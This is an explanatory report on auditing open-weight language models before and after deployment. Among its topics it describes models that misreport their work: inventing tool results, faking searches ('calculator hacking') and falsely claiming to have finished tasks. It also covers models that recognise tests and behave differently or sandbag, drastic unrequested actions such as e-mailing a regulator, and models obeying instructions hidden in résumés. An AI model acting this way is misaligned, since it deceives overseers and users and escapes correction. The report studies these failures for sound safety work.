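The rate of invented tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted nearly all of the rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

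Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods, including OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the failures that both the simulation and these tests covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the tests could not show a change.

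The other simple method assumes that the new model will fail at the same rate as the last one. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 failure rates, but the planned statistical test, which scored each method by the probability it had given to the observed counts, showed no overall advantage. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer for 8. Forecasts are most useful for these larger changes, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much.

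The headline accuracy figure is a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. Even a crude forecast will correlate well, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

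The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not significantly beat either simple method. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the Challenging Prompts at first. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected errors in its baselines, which left that advantage only just significant. Williams and colleagues say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

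When GPT-5.4 replied in the simulation to openings from its own real conversations, its failure rates still differed from those in real use. OpenAI therefore attributed most of the largest errors to the simulated environment, which probably differed from the real one in the software that generated the replies. It estimates that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This matters for auditors of open-weight models, because a library whose test reproduces every enquiry accurately but leaves out the city's search tool may repeat OpenAI's mistake on a larger scale.

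There is less evidence that the search finds new kinds of misbehaviour. The only example is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team established afterwards that the search would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4 they found nothing new above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the search catches anything that occurs ten times in 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

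### A public substitute for private logs

A library has no ChatGPT logs and may have no logs at all, since people run downloaded models on their own machines. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote.

Three GPT-5 models each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given failure 63.9% of the time, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

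With an average error of 2.44, a library can distinguish a failure that happens once in 100 replies from one in 10,000, but it cannot show that one model fails 20% less often than another.

The library has an advantage over outsiders who study OpenAI's models, because whoever runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning it writes before its answer, while OpenAI doesn't publish its models' reasoning in full. Some failures are visible only in that reasoning, as when a model notes that a fact is made up and then states it anyway. When the graders went without the reasoning, the average error on such failures rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that may be due to chance.

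The library couldn't check its forecasts against real use. OpenAI could, which is how it knows that the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44. If the library forecast failure rates for the 70-billion-parameter model, it couldn't assume that the same error applied. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues say it may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies'. It has also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on it.

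WildChat users also weren't asking about rubbish collection, so the city's own past enquiries would be a much better source of opening messages for the help desk, if residents' privacy can be protected. If residents sent those enquiries to human staff, the wording may differ from what they would write to a machine. The enquiries also don't show how a resident responds to the model's first answer. That may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI's early experiments with simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

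### When the model can tell that it's a test

The remaining premise is that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might follow rules more carefully than it otherwise would. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either behaviour would make the model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced sandbagging and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

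Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name.

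Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, 1.2% to 26.8% of cases included a remark in GPT-5.2's reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. AI monitors that read these remarks judged that they influenced the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the simulated conversations. With replayed conversations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

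This is a strong argument for replaying real requests. The library's 500 enquiries came from real residents, so they should look less like exam questions than enquiries written by staff would. Auditors could still make them look like a test by adding "answer in at most five sentences, for marking" to each one.

### How realistic are simulated audits?

Auditors can't test every behaviour by replaying real conversations, because few of them give a model the chance to leak a password or sabotage a program. Testers must create that chance. A common tool for this is Petri, in which one AI model plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use. When Kissane and colleagues showed models such an audit alongside a real conversation, the models rated the audit as less realistic 95% of the time.

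In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow this gap. At each step of their audit, the auditing model writes four versions of its next move. A copy of the tested model criticises each version twice, then picks the one that looks most like real use. The researchers measured how often the tested model judged the resulting audit more realistic than an example of real use. It would do so 50% of the time if the two were indistinguishable.

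| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement closes 40% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6's starting score and 50%. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which started with very low scores, it closes about 10% of the gap.

Their second technique, for coding audits, runs the tested model inside software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools are real. This raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. Combining the two techniques gave the best result for every model, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor re-create 50 ordinary coding sessions, to check whether the models were reacting to suspicious tasks or to false surroundings. Even then, neither technique alone brought Sonnet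 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so the surroundings cause much of the problem.

More realistic audits also found different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were buried in routine work. In ordinary audits, the harm had been explicit and the model had refused. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour. In ordinary audits it had taken drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator, in contrived situations that the realistic audits didn't create. An unrealistic audit can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so an auditor can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

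Making the audits more realistic also made them stray further from the behaviour they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. When the researchers spent similar sums on longer ordinary audits, they found more misbehaviour but in less believable situations. Auditors may prefer the longer audits for finding out whether a model can misbehave at all, but they need the realistic ones to learn how it will behave in use.

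Starting from a real session seems to work better than inventing one. In an experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a model to imitate tool results. When that model had the original session, the project's files and records of similar tool calls, GPT-5.4 mistook the imitation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. These figures aren't directly comparable with Petri's because GPT-5.4 judged only the last part of each session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) combines the approaches by continuing an audit from a real session. Its comparison set includes real sessions in which an agent misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify a session as an audit.

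### Do these results carry over to open-weight models?

Every figure for deployment simulation comes from OpenAI's closed models, and Ahlqvist and colleagues state that they tested no open-weight ones. An open-weight model might recognise tests more or less often than GPT-5.2 does. The methods are easier to apply to open-weight models than the figures are, because anyone with the weights can replay conversations or run a Petri audit.

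With the weights, outsiders can also run tests that they can't run on a closed model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo3 and Gemma4. It compares a model's internal activity during real conversations with its activity during test questions, and extracts a direction that separates the two. Researchers can then steer the model, which means adding a multiple of that direction to its internal activity as it runs. This should make the model act more, or less, as though it were being tested.

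A library could use steering to check a safety result. If the model still refuses dangerous requests when auditors steer it away from evaluation awareness, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on recognising the test. If it stops refusing, the original result is suspect. But the steering direction may partly reflect something simpler, such as the difference between tidy test questions and untidy chat, and strong steering can make a model's answers worse in general. Auditors would also need to steer in a few random directions to see how much change any disturbance causes. They can't assume that a setting from one model suits another. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers in which the evaluation-awareness signal appears change with a model's size.

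### Why an imperfect forecast may be good enough

Pre-release tests can predict some failures in use. OpenAI's forecasts for several common failures were close. It expected GPT-5.4 to falsely claim to have finished a task in 281 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 259. Common, ordinary failures are the easiest to forecast because a sample contains plenty of them, and many of the help desk's likely failures are of this kind.

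A buyer often needs to know only which model is better, which takes less accuracy than predicting how often each one fails. If a test makes every model look twice as reliable as it is, the order doesn't change. Suppose a test predicts 30 wrong answers in 1,000 from one model and 10 from another. Even if the two predictions are wrong in opposite directions, the order is still right as long as each is off by a factor of less than about 1.7. If each were off by a factor of 2.44, the WildChat average, the predicted rates would have to differ by a factor of about six to guarantee the right order. This calculation is pessimistic because errors from the same test will often be in the same direction.

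However, the ranking holds in use only if the test's errors are similar for each model. Of the two models with staff review, Model A did better on the test but worse for residents because its mistakes were of a different kind. Before relying on a ranking, the library should read a sample of each model's wrong answers. If both models make the same sorts of mistakes, the one that makes fewer in the test is probably the better choice for the city, even when nobody can predict its failure rate.

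## When does an audit result stop applying?

A forecast for the help desk applies to the system the auditors tested, which the city will probably change within a year or two. The city may rent space on a commercial host, switch to a smaller copy of the model, train the model on the city's own letters, or let the model change residents' permits. Each change would make some of the findings unreliable, but not all of them.

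| Change | What still holds | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Another host | The review of the licence and model card | Whether the host runs the same model, how it answers with the host's settings, and how fast |
| Quantisation | The licence, and the file's origin if the library made the copy | Accuracy, harmful replies and needless refusals |
| Well-meant fine-tuning | The history of the original model | Accuracy and every safety test |
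| Merging with another model | The history of each parent | All behaviour, and whether the two licences are compatible |
| New system prompt | Everything about the file | Accuracy, refusals and resistance to hostile prompts |
| Document search | Accuracy when the model has the right page | Whether the search finds that page, and whether hidden instructions work |
| Tools | Findings about plain answers, if the prompt stays the same | What the model does with the tools, and who can make it do so |

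The tampering results for the original file still apply after all of these changes, because an attacker can ignore the city's version and download the original. If the city publishes its own fine-tuned or merged version, that version needs tampering tests too.

### Does the host run the model it names?

If the city runs the model itself, it can compare the file's hash with that of the audited version. On a commercial host it sees only the model's replies, and the host may have quantised the model to save money without telling the city.

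Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to check a host from its replies alone. The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the published weights, and collects about ten replies to each. For any two replies to the same prompt, let *S* be the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the host and the trusted copy is then

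*D* = average *S* within the trusted replies + average *S* within the host's replies − 2 × average *S* between the two sets.

If the averages are 12, 12 and 12, *D* is zero and the two batches look alike. If they are 12, 14 and 11, *D* is 4. To allow for chance, the tester measures how large *D* gets when both batches come from the trusted copy.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints, each a single model on one company's service, offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed on every model they offered. Each check cost a dollar or less. The team published its code and data so that others can repeat the work. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, as disclosed in the paper.

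A failed check shows a difference, which may not be a fault. Distance from the original weights was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy. But some distances were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Hosts can also differ for honest reasons. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that they choose their own randomness settings, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them, and that these choices can look like a swapped model when a host is checked against one reference copy. That would be a false alarm for someone trying to catch fraud, but the differences still matter to the city because a hidden system prompt could change the advice its residents get.

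A dishonest host is harder to catch if it sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and answers the rest honestly, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. In the formula above, *D* shrinks with the square of that fraction, so swapping 10% of requests produces only 1% of the signal of a complete swap. A host can also change its practice the day after a check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, since it covers only the replies the tester collected. A city that depends on a host should repeat the check at irregular intervals and contractually require the host to announce changes.

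### The 4-bit copy

The audit covered the 16-bit file, not the 4-bit copy that the city would run on its own server. That copy may refuse fewer harmful requests even if it writes just as well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. With Q4_K_M, another common format, the refusal rate changed by at most 3 points.

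None of these models was much larger than 7 billion parameters, and AI judges graded the replies. Rounding may affect a 70-billion-parameter model less. But even if the 4-bit copy scored 460 when retested, its refusals could still have changed.

Earlier audits of quantised models disagreed about whether rounding the weights makes models refuse less or more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found both effects among three small models. When the tester supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, against 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original (34.8% against 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The third model showed no significant change.

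The change depends on the particular rounding errors a program makes, so it cannot be predicted from the number of bits. When Kaya shuffled the errors, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the change. Applying half of each error to Llama produced a drop of 5.8 points, a little over half of the full 10.3. Q4_K_M changed neither of the two affected models, which agrees with Kadadekar's result but does not guarantee the same for a model twenty times as large.

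Kaya's 8-bit copies were almost equivalent to the originals, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the library should pair the results prompt by prompt, as it would when comparing two models. Llama at 4 bits switched from compliance to refusal on 54 prompts and from refusal to compliance on 13, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. That test used 400 prompts, which a small library could manage for every copy it lists.

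### Training on the city's own letters

Next, the city might fine-tune the model on 20,000 letters written by its staff so that the replies sound like the city's. The letters are harmless, but training on them may still weaken the model's safeguards.

In the classic study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on one pass through Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after this training, and GPT-4 graded the replies. The share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on a second harmless dataset led to somewhat smaller rises.

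The losses were larger for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, so a quick retest on one subject could miss most of the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the losses worse. Mixing in examples of proper refusals helped only partly. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did not lower it further.

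*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same kind of loss after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels and computer code. It used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, so the size of the effect in a current 70-billion-parameter model is uncertain. The cause is also unsettled. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and that it depends on a small part of the weights. It adds that harmless-looking examples which damage safety tend to pass the filters that catch openly harmful ones. The city therefore can't make the training safe just by screening the letters, and has to test the trained model as well.

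Merging combines the weights of two models with the same design, often by averaging them. Someone might merge the help-desk model with a version that is better at Turkish. Audits of the two original models don't establish how the merged model will behave, because averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by two weights in turn. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3. Averaging the two models makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. Real merges usually work much better than this, but only a test of the merged file can show how well.

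### Same model, different job

An audit may no longer apply once a model is given a new prompt, a search tool or a new role, even though its weights haven't changed. Roy, Majumdar and Deb show why in *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit of hiring systems. They had four open-weight models assess 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, and varied how the models gave their judgements.

MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When the only choices were "shortlist" and "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time. Auditors would have concluded that missing qualifications affect the model's output if they had tested the scores, but not if they had tested the yes-or-no decisions. When comparing two résumés, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger one less than half the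 time if it came first.

When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models followed 65% of requests from an unauthorised user to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. A prompt that forbade such changes cut this to 6%. Roy and colleagues also hid instructions inside résumés. Combining a warning with special marking of the résumé's text made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro much less likely to follow the hidden instructions, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following them. A city that swaps one model for another, or adds document search, therefore has to test its protections again.

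With document search, the 92% accuracy applies only when the tool finds the right page. If it finds the right page for 85% of enquiries and the model fails on the rest, about 78% of answers will be right. This is a rough estimate, since pages that are hard to find may also be hard to understand.

Roy and colleagues conclude that readiness must be assessed for a particular configuration and "scope of delegation", meaning how much of the decision an organisation hands over. A recruiter who reads a score beside the résumé can overrule it, but a program that rejects everyone below 60 applies the score without review. Suppose the help desk's staff check each draft and catch half of the 80 wrong ones in every 1,000, so 40 reach residents. If the city stops the checks to save money, all 80 will reach them. The software is unchanged and the test score is as accurate as before, but the case for using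 the model is much weaker.

Giving the model tools delegates even more to it. If it can cancel parking permits, an error could cancel a resident's permit rather than just misinform her. A system prompt can state who may request a cancellation, but the surrounding software has to establish who the user is and enforce the limit, as Roy and colleagues say of hiring exceptions. The retest should therefore include attempts to bypass that software. Roy and colleagues used fixed attacks in their own tests, so persistent attackers could succeed more often than the reported percentages.

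### Why a withdrawal can't reach the copies

A retest sometimes finds a fault serious enough for the library to withdraw the model. The effect on users then depends on who runs the model. When OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, ChatGPT users got the earlier behaviour without doing anything, because OpenAI controlled the machines that handled their requests.

If gpt-oss has a fault, OpenAI can publish a corrected version and ask hubs to remove the old one, but everyone with a copy has to hear about the correction, believe it, and replace the file. If a notice reaches 60% of the 10,000 organisations running a model, and half of those replace it, 7,000 will still be running the faulty version. Casper and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Models that others have fine-tuned from the faulty version may also have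 the fault, under different names.

The library should keep a withdrawn model's entry and mark it as withdrawn, with the date, the reason and the file's hash, so that anyone who finds an old copy on a server can look it up. It may also want to keep the file in a closed archive for researchers studying the fault. Attackers can also learn where to look from a public notice. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guide, quoted by Help Net Security, organisations should assess and reduce the risk promptly because "adversaries may act on the same information". For a dangerous flaw, the library could warn registered users a few days before everyone else, though a warning sent to thousands of people won't stay secret for long.

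### Keeping a result current

People can tell whether an audit result still applies only if they know exactly which system was audited, and the model's name isn't enough to identify it. For the help desk, the version record should include the hashes of the weights and the smaller files that come with them, the quantisation settings, the software that runs the model, the system prompt, the list of tools, and the date of the search index. If any of these changes, the system gets a new version number, and someone has to decide what to retest.

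Audit findings go out of date at different rates. A hash match doesn't expire. A finding that a model answers housing benefit questions accurately holds until the rules change, after which the same model can give wrong answers. Resistance to jailbreaks weakens as people invent new ones, and a failed tampering attack becomes weaker evidence of tamper resistance each year as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. A single expiry date for the whole audit would be too late for some findings and needlessly early for others. The library could start by treating accuracy results as valid for a year and hostile-prompt results for six months, then shorten these periods if retests keep finding changes.

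Some events call for a retest before the next scheduled date. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guide recommends watching for new variants of a model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported vulnerabilities. It also recommends keeping controls that an organisation can update quickly, such as filters and access limits, because corrected weights may be released long after a threat appears. The city could update its filter to block a newly discovered attack that afternoon and run the full retest the following week.

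Not every trigger needs a full audit. After a small change to the prompt, rerunning 100 old questions and the jailbreaks that worked last time might be enough. After fine-tuning, the city should repeat the whole audit. Qi and colleagues suggest that a licence could require anyone who releases a fine-tuned version to pass the original developer's safety checks first. Responsible users might comply, but they concede that such terms are hard to enforce against others.

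Notices also have to reach users who didn't download from the library directly. The library can write to the city, but perhaps not to the three neighbouring towns that copied the city's system. It could make passing on notices a condition of download, or it could publish a machine-readable list of withdrawn hashes for software to check each night, which doesn't depend on anyone remembering to forward a notice.

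### What anyone can see after release

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that audits should continue throughout a system's life, because users, data and surroundings change in ways that testers can't anticipate before deployment. It also observes that no single party sees everything, because a company's staff have the deepest technical access, while outsiders and users see failures that never appeared in the laboratory. The view of an open-weight model is more fragmented, because the developer doesn't see most of its use.

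| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own service, and faults that people report | Conversations on other people's machines |
| Open hub | Downloads and newly uploaded variants | What anyone does with them |
| Commercial host | Requests to its own machines | Other hosts and private servers |
| City | Its own conversations and complaints | Whether other cities have the same problem |
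| Library | Whatever the others choose to send it | Nearly everything else |

Incident reports are the easiest information for the library to collect. One detailed report that the model invented a benefit deadline can be enough to trigger a retest. Counts of reports are much less useful. Suppose Model A has 40 reports from 20 million answers and Model B has 10 from 1 million. B looks worse, with 10 reports per million answers to A's 2. But if A's users report one failure in ten and B's users report one in two, both models fail 20 times per million answers.

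Evaluations of self-driving cars have had this problem for years. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe California's reports of "disengagements", which are interventions during tests on public roads. Companies choose their own routes and conditions, so a company testing on empty roads could easily report fewer disengagements than a better one testing downtown, and the state itself says the figures aren't meant for comparing companies. National crash reports may be incomplete or duplicated, and don't include the distance driven. A study of Waymo's cars was more informative because it compared their crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. However, Waymo supplied the mileage and had an obvious interest in the result.

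Compliance records have a similar weakness. The city may be able to prove that it verified the hash, trained its staff, held its quarterly reviews and retested on time. But one answer in five about housing benefit could still be wrong, because the records cover only what the city did, not what happened to residents. They are still worth keeping, because without them nobody could tell which version gave the wrong answers.

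Someone has to read conversations to measure outcomes. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem of detecting when a system breaks a stated limit. For example, the city could have a benefits adviser check 100 random conversations a month and raise an alarm if 14 or more contain a wrong answer. If accuracy is still 92%, this gives a false alarm about once every three years. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the chance of an alarm is about two in three each month and nearly nine in ten within two months.

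The city should decide beforehand what counts as a wrong answer. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica and the program's developer relied on the same data but used different definitions of fairness. ProPublica called the program unfair because it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend, and the developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for different groups.

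Cities could also send the library their monthly totals: conversations held, conversations marked, errors found and the version in use. This wouldn't expose what any resident wrote. If 50 cities each marked 100 conversations a month, the library would have 60,000 a year, enough to notice failures far too rare for any one city to find. But the cities that volunteer are probably the better-run ones, so their average would make the model look better than it is. They would also run different prompts, tools and copies of the model, and a good average could hide one city whose help desk was failing badly.
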